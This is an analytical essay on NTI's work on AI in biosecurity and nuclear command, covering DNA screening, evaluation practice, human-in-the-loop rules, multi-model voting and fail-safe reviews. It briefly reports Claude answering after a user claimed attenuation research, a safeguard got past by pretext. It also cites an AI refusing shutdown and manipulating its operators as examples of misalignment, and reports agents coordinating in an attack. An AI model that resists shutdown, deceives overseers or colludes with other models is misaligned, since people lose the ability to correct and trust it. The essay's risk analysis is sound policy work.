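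This information gives the company some context, though it doesn't prove that a sequence is safe. Without it, according to NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture*, the company has to choose between a slow, costly enquiry and filling the order without knowing enough. An unfamiliar sequence is easier to accept if it has a long, sensible history of edits than if it has no recorded history.

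The proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with the design software, which is a large assumption when so many tools are open. It also needs competing software companies to agree on details as small as letter case, because two programs could write the same sequence in capitals and in lower case and get different checksums. A missing record will not mean much until most honest customers send one. Jordan still called the system a prototype in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, Google DeepMind is working on a related idea, adapting its watermark for AI-generated material, SynthID, to biology.

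Governments have shown more interest in screening itself. In February 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require DNA makers to screen orders and verify their customers. Teran calls it a welcome step that builds on years of advocacy by NTI and its partners. It would replace voluntary screening with a mandatory check at the point where a check is most useful, because an open model cannot make its own DNA. But the bill relies on comparing sequences with known threats, a method the redesigned proteins evaded, so Teran also wants screening for what a sequence would do.

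### The horizon scans

Every six months NTI publishes a survey of what AI can do in biology and what it may be able to do within three years. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* page, the surveys draw on published research, company reports and the views of roughly 10 to 20 experts, some of whom return each time to keep the surveys comparable. One of the forum's working groups comments on each draft. The intended readers are legislators, biosecurity researchers and the people who build the AI tools.

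The first scan raised doubts about whether companies' voluntary safety practices could keep pace with the technology. The second, for spring 2026, found mostly steady improvement. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had shown GPT-5 designing and running 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, but such laboratories could still do only certain kinds of work. The experts expected a larger change in two to five years, when AI models may design molecules, have machines test them, and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. Teran warns that progress could then be rapid and "hard to reverse once underway".

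A six-monthly survey can quickly go out of date. Teran stopped collecting material at the beginning of April, then had to add a passage on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both came out that month. Several experts also raised the more basic problem that developers are producing more and more test results, but no one has settled how much risk is acceptable. Without such limits, governments and companies do not know how to respond to a worrying score, which is close to Panjabi's argument for triggers.

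### Work with Chinese organisations

NTI's newest working group focuses on how AI models are tested. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and takes technical advice from SecureBio. When NTI launched the group, it said the members included evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives a reason why these evaluators can get different results from the same model. Setting a model to "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and evaluators do not always report the setting.

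The group also wants to distinguish three kinds of assessment that people often confuse. Capability tests show what a model can do on certain tasks, safeguard tests show whether particular controls prevent it from giving harmful help, and human uplift studies show whether people do better with the model than without it. NTI says that none of these directly measures biological risk. Measuring that also requires an account of who the attacker is and which obstacle the AI would remove. The group plans to produce a research agenda, a common vocabulary and a standard form for reporting results. In one exercise, members will decide how they would respond to the same finding, to see where their judgements differ.

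Membership in the group is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list. Participants may discuss only information that is already public, and may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory methods. The group will not certify models, audit companies or decide on releases. These limits make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, but they exclude the unpublished results that might be the most informative. For now the group concentrates on abilities relevant to deliberate misuse, so it largely leaves out biological harm caused by an AI agent's own unexpected behaviour.

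After American and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2025, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. They call for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, joint assessment of new biological risks, and technical safeguards for AI. They also say that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use.

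The agreement on mandatory screening is the most useful part because a DNA maker in one country can supply a customer in another. But it came from a "Track II" dialogue, one between experts without the authority to commit their governments. The statement concentrates on misuse by non-state actors, a natural starting point for rivals because neither has to discuss the other's intentions. NTI's announcement also mentions accidents.

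### Two responses to Anthropic

NTI could test its view against actual cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which described scientists who had used Claude for potentially dangerous research. NTI published two responses within two weeks of each other, and they raise rather different concerns.

David Stiefel of NTI | bio wrote the first, *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. Stiefel takes the report as evidence that misuse is no longer hypothetical and that safeguards can deal with it, because Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case. Stiefel writes that "this is not a story about AI systems running amok," which is a fair description of these cases, since people chose what to ask for. The cases don't show whether AI systems might be dangerous in other ways, and Stiefel notes that the report does not address recent suggestions of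 an imminent AI-driven catastrophe.

The optimism about safeguards slightly exceeds the evidence. A company can report only the misuse it has noticed. The second response, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* by Nathan Paxton, quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude supplied information in one case because the user said the work was about attenuation, or making a pathogen weaker. The safeguards that act while the model is answering did not block it. Anthropic may have disrupted the activity later, but by then the user had at least some of the answers.

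Paxton is more concerned with why a state would want biological weapons. These weapons are slow and unpredictable, so their usefulness is not obvious, and a state's reasons for wanting them depend on its wider strategy and its beliefs about its rivals. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders usually assume the worst of each other and let suspicion spread from one area of rivalry to the next. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping the most advanced AI from China. China might see this as a threat and also revise its view of American intentions on bioweapons, which could start an arms race.

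Paxton attributes the "10-25 percent chance of ending humanity" to "leading voices" who say AI is progressing towards a power never known before, and uses the figure as part of the American talk that Chinese leaders hear. A country locked out of a technology that its rival describes this way has reason to be afraid, whatever reassurances the rival offers. The argument does not depend on the figure being correct, and Paxton does not present it as NTI's own estimate.

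The least certain step in this argument is the one from fearing American AI to suspecting an American bioweapons programme, which rests on a general theory of how leaders think. If Paxton is right, NTI's other safeguards would do little about the danger, because a state with its own laboratories does not need access to a managed model or an order from a commercial DNA maker. The joint statement with CACDA does not address it either, because it concentrates on non-state actors. Paxton looks instead to the American and Chinese presidents, who were meeting that day.

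### Accidents

Misuse also dominates the wider debate on AI and biology, which some critics think is a mistake. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (October 2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI expands what researchers can do. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes a similar case. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. It is especially concerned about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but handle dangerous material without proper safety systems.

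NTI's products would help with some of this. A hobbyist with no relevant affiliation could not easily get a high-risk design tool under the managed access framework, and might fail a DNA maker's customer checks. But neither safeguard would prevent an accident by a vetted scientist.

NTI | bio addressed accidents more directly in *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, which Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan published on 2 October 2026. They argue that people take more care when they know they may have to pay for damage, and that insurers can encourage safer practice through their prices and conditions. This approach suits accidents better than checking users does, because it gives well-meaning people a reason to be careful. But it is hard to apply when one company supplies the AI model, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. If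 an infection then spreads abroad, it is unclear which country's courts would decide who was responsible, or whose insurance would pay.

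## AI in nuclear weapons systems and the limits of human control

In its nuclear work, NTI worries more about what the people in charge of the weapons will believe in a crisis than about who may use an AI tool. Its nuclear experts had taken up AI two years before NTI | bio's report. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 2021, Hruby and Miller (2021) considered what AI might do in nuclear weapons systems over the following ten years. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, where she worked on nuclear weapons, had just become the US under secretary for nuclear security. Nina Miller had been an intern at NTI.

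They thought some use of AI in these systems was probably inevitable, so they tried to work out which uses were worth the risk.

| Use of AI | What it could offer | What could go wrong | Hruby and Miller's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting communications | Detects cyberattacks and reroutes messages around damage | Gives attackers a new target | Most benefit for the least risk |
| Decision support | Combines information and helps leaders compare responses | Passes mistakes from conventional military systems to nuclear commanders | Useful, with manageable risks |
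| Early warning | Gives a faster and fuller picture of an attack | Produces a false warning that people cannot check in time | Probably helpful with today's sensors, less clear with new ones |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Evade defences and find moving targets | Behave unpredictably or fall victim to hacking | Ban them until the technology is better understood |
| Automatic retaliation | Responds even if an attack kills the country's leaders | Starts a nuclear war by mistake | Avoid |

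According to the entry on early warning, better sensors and AI could reveal when a country is preparing its mobile missiles for launch. A country with a small arsenal relies on hiding those missiles, and might fire them early if it could no longer hide them. None of the four causes of catastrophe fits this case well, because the AI would be working correctly and nobody would be misusing it.

Hruby and Miller recommended more research on making AI safe enough for such uses, including ways for it to fail safely. They also asked nuclear-armed states to declare what they would and would not let AI do, and called for international talks on the subject. One suggested declaration was that humans would always authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

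### The human-in-the-loop rule

Most nuclear-armed states have since made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Department of Defense's definition, under which a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing.

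In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The previous review, in 2018, did not mention AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the US policy in May 2026. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also expressed support for the principle in some form.

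Support for the principle is broad, but according to the Arms Control Association, these states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia objects to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

The American promise is wider than the one Biden and Xi made together because it also covers the information that reaches the president. This is where an AI model is most likely to be involved. But requiring a person to take part does not ensure that the person can tell whether the model is right. In 2021, Hruby and Miller put the time for deciding how to respond to an intercontinental missile attack at about 15 minutes, and warned that people might not notice an AI's error or reach their own answer in time.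 People may also trust the system too little at first and too much later.

There is also pressure to loosen the rule. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued to Congress that people should be on the loop in missile detection because machines are faster. He was talking about detection, not the decision to launch, but that decision can depend heavily on what the detection system reports.

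### "Good decisions based on bad information"

FutureSafe's first report, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), starts from this problem. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for it, and they describe the range of answers without claiming a consensus. Several interviewees had close ties to NTI, among them Ernest Moniz, its vice chair Des Browne, and Dimitri Kusnezov, who now leads FutureSafe. Ray Rothrock was both an interviewee and a funder. The interviews are therefore a good guide to the concerns of people around NTI but only limited evidence on whether those concerns are justified.

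The report groups the dangers into three risks:

- **New vulnerabilities in nuclear forces.** Phones, cameras and commercial databases hold a great deal of information about the people who run these forces. An enemy could use AI to identify them and send each one a different threat or deception. One interviewee described "digital decimation", an attack planned over years that would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10% or more.
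- **New routes to nuclear use.** Conventional weapons can increasingly threaten nuclear forces, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when its drones struck Russian bomber bases. A country might mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear one.
- **Proliferation and terrorism.** Several interviewees feared that AI could help someone enrich uranium in secret, though they also stressed how hard it is to build and maintain a nuclear arsenal.

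The case against relying on the human-in-the-loop rule comes mainly from the first of these. The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, which makes the president's sources of information an attractive target. An enemy might corrupt the data that American systems use, blind some sensors, and send fake audio or video of people the president trusts. A language model could then turn the mixture of true and false reports into a polished briefing almost instantly. Because briefings of that quality used to require experienced staff to weigh the evidence, the president might assume they had done so. With only minutes to choose from a short list of prepared options, the president might pick a reasonable response to an attack that was not happening.

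Interviewees called this "good decisions based on bad information". The same methods could persuade a president that a real attack was a false alarm, or that American forces could not respond to it. In each case a human makes the decision, so following the rule does not prevent the disaster. Shaw and colleagues therefore regard the rule as necessary but insufficient.

They do not estimate how likely any of this is, which would be difficult. The argument still seems sound to me as far as it goes, because it depends only on a leader being short of time and unable to check the evidence. It may not even require an enemy, as Herbert Lin, another of the interviewees, argues with Paul Slovic in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). Lin and Slovic warn that current AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with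 information.

The report's three opportunities are more reliable warning, nuclear forces that are harder to disrupt and less likely to provoke an arms race, and better tools for arms control and for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Some ideas respond directly to the dangers. For example, Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, suggested planting decoy profiles of people such as missile officers in commercial databases, so that anyone who targeted them would reveal that an attack was under way.

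The two recommendations to Congress are more general. One is a national commission on nuclear security in the age of AI, which would focus on weaknesses in the people and networks behind nuclear forces. The other is a set of incentives and new bodies to bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex. One body would be modeled on the US Space Development Agency, whose motto means "Always Faster". This emphasis on speed is in tension with the 2021 paper, in which Hruby and Miller wanted reliable ways of testing AI before its use in nuclear systems.

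### Voting between AI models

The report also suggests a more specific safeguard, a "multi-model rule" for early warning. Several distinct AI models would examine the evidence and vote, so that one model's mistake could not cause a false warning on its own. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

An example with invented numbers, not NTI's, shows the difference between independent and shared errors. Suppose three models each mistake a harmless event for an attack 1% of the time, and the system gives a warning when at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false warning is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If half of each model's errors instead have a cause common to all three, the models are wrong together 0.5% of the time, and voting can't catch those errors. Coinciding independent errors add less than 0.01%, so the total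 is still about 0.5%.

Over 1,000 harmless events, a single model would give about ten false warnings. Three independent models would give fewer than one, while three that share errors would give about five. Requiring all three to agree would barely reduce the five and would make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

Different models are quite likely to make the same errors in this field. Nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the models partly on synthetic data from computer simulations. If they all used the same simulations, the models could learn the same incorrect patterns for recognizing an attack. An enemy who sent false signals to a sensor could also cause errors in every model that relied on it.

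U.S. and Russian warning systems already have some protection because they compare data from satellites that detect a missile's heat with data from radars that track its flight. Something that fools one will often not fool the other. According to Hruby and Miller, AI might save time by predicting a missile's course before radar detects it. Leaders would have longer to think, but for part of that time they would not have radar's independent check. Adding another kind of sensor may be more useful than adding another model that reads the same data.

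There is still a good case for using AI in early warning. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), by Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided that its users allow for the strengths and limits of both humans and machines. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) also notes that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. Nuclear-armed states had close calls long before modern AI, so AI should be compared with the existing system, including its faults. However, developers can test a model on real missile launches but not on a large attack, which is the case that matters most.

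Another approach is to make the response depend less on the warning. Hruby and Miller describe a proposal called "decide under attack" by the retired admiral James Winnefeld, later one of FutureSafe's interviewees. The president would decide how to respond while missiles appeared to be in flight, but the military would carry out the order only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting a number of hours. A false alarm would not lead to retaliation because there would be no explosions to confirm, whether the AI had made a mistake, been deceived by an enemy, or disobeyed its operators. The drawback is that a country under real attack could lose some of its weapons before using them.

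### Fail-safe reviews

NTI has put much of its effort into persuading governments to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent reviews of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of their nuclear weapons. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of preventive measures: coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code, physical switches that prevent a detonation if other safety steps fail, and the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone.

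These measures protect well against an accident or a rogue officer. They would not stop a president from responding to a false warning with a valid order, since the officers would have the right codes and would be doing their duty. To deal with that danger, a review has to examine both the weapons and the information that reaches the president.

NTI worked with Congress to obtain a new American review, which Congress required in 2022 and the reviewers finished in 2024. In February 2023 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, whose conveners included Moniz and Sam Nunn, called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct its own. APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* describes workshops held since then with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, though these fall far short of the government reviews the group called for.

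A government can start a review without negotiating with anyone, which is a practical advantage when treaties are in poor shape. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that the year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House sees more hope for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than in many related areas. Without some agreement, though, a state has little way of knowing whether its rivals' reviews were any good.

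In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams, a co-author of the FutureSafe report, explains why AI makes these reviews harder. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions. AI is developing quickly outside direct government control and affects many connected systems at once. Few frontier AI developers understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

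Williams concludes that all nuclear-armed states need a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. That seems right, but the argument also counts against relying on periodic reviews. A supplier could update a model a month after reviewers approved it, and the version in use would then be one they had never examined. Reviews would need to continue between formal inspections, or at least control when anyone may change a model.

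Governments would also need a standard for what counts as safe. An article in War on the Rocks proposes borrowing one from civil nuclear regulation. A government would estimate the probability of an accidental launch for a particular combination of AI and other systems and keep it below an acceptable limit, rather than asking only whether a human is in the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin puts meaningful human control first among five principles, but a government could apply both standards.

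A numerical limit would at least make governments look at how the whole system performs, which the human-in-the-loop rule does not. I doubt anyone could calculate the number with much confidence. In the three-model example, the answer changed by a factor of about 17 depending on how far the models' errors had a shared cause, and there is very little real data on nuclear attacks to settle that question. The estimate might be more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one safe.

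### AI that escapes human control

The safeguards so far deal mainly with AI that makes mistakes or that an enemy has manipulated. NTI has written less about AI that acts against the wishes of the people using it. Hruby and Miller concentrated on the narrow AI of 2021 and thought more general systems were probably a decade or two from maturity.

Shaw and colleagues define misalignment broadly, to include both an AI tool whose results differ from what its users want and one that "develops interests that diverge from those of its users". Their examples are an AI that refuses an order to turn itself off and one that tries to manipulate the people who gave the order. They add that AI can fail in unpredictable ways that prevent people from intervening promptly, and that such failures could be catastrophic in nuclear security.

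This clearly describes how loss of control might begin, but the report does not develop it into a nuclear scenario. Its stated focus is how adversaries might use new technologies, rather than "how AI might come to control nuclear weapons". The sentence that defines this focus also sets aside the question of AI helping less capable groups to obtain nuclear weapons, yet one of the report's three risks is proliferation and terrorism. Misalignment gets no comparable treatment, and neither recommendation specifically addresses it.

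That choice is understandable in a report about adversaries, but it leaves a gap in the safeguards. Voting between models, for example, works only if the models don't coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were unrelated to nuclear weapons, but their coordination is a reason to test whether supposedly separate models really are separate. Williams's September article comes closer to addressing this problem, since a misaligned system would violate the assumption that systems behave largely as designed.

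NTI's public work also groups AI with its traditional concerns. In a poll it commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80% of registered US voters said that working with China on catastrophic threats from nuclear risks, AI development and bioterrorism was in the national security interest. NTI reported this under a headline about AI risks, but the question doesn't specify whether the danger comes from people using AI or from AI itself.

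Public statements on extreme AI risk give little evidence of the views of NTI's leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023, calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first 50 names on its list include the cryptographer Martin Hellman, whom FutureSafe later interviewed, but none of NTI's three leaders, Christine Wormuth, Moniz and Nunn. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. Retired admiral Mike Mullen, another FutureSafe interviewee, signed it. The signatories highlighted by the institute do not include NTI's leaders, but they are only a few of the nearly 65,000 people who signed.

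Moniz and Nunn have been more explicit about older nuclear dangers. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists their 2021 *Washington Post* article urging Biden to do more to prevent an accidental launch, as well as the 2023 call for fail-safe reviews. Moniz also encouraged Hruby and Miller to examine the benefits and dangers of technology in nuclear weapons systems. The FutureSafe report thanks Wormuth, Moniz and Nunn for their vision and leadership but attributes no view on loss of control to them. Moniz was interviewed for the report, which leaves most interviewees' comments anonymous.
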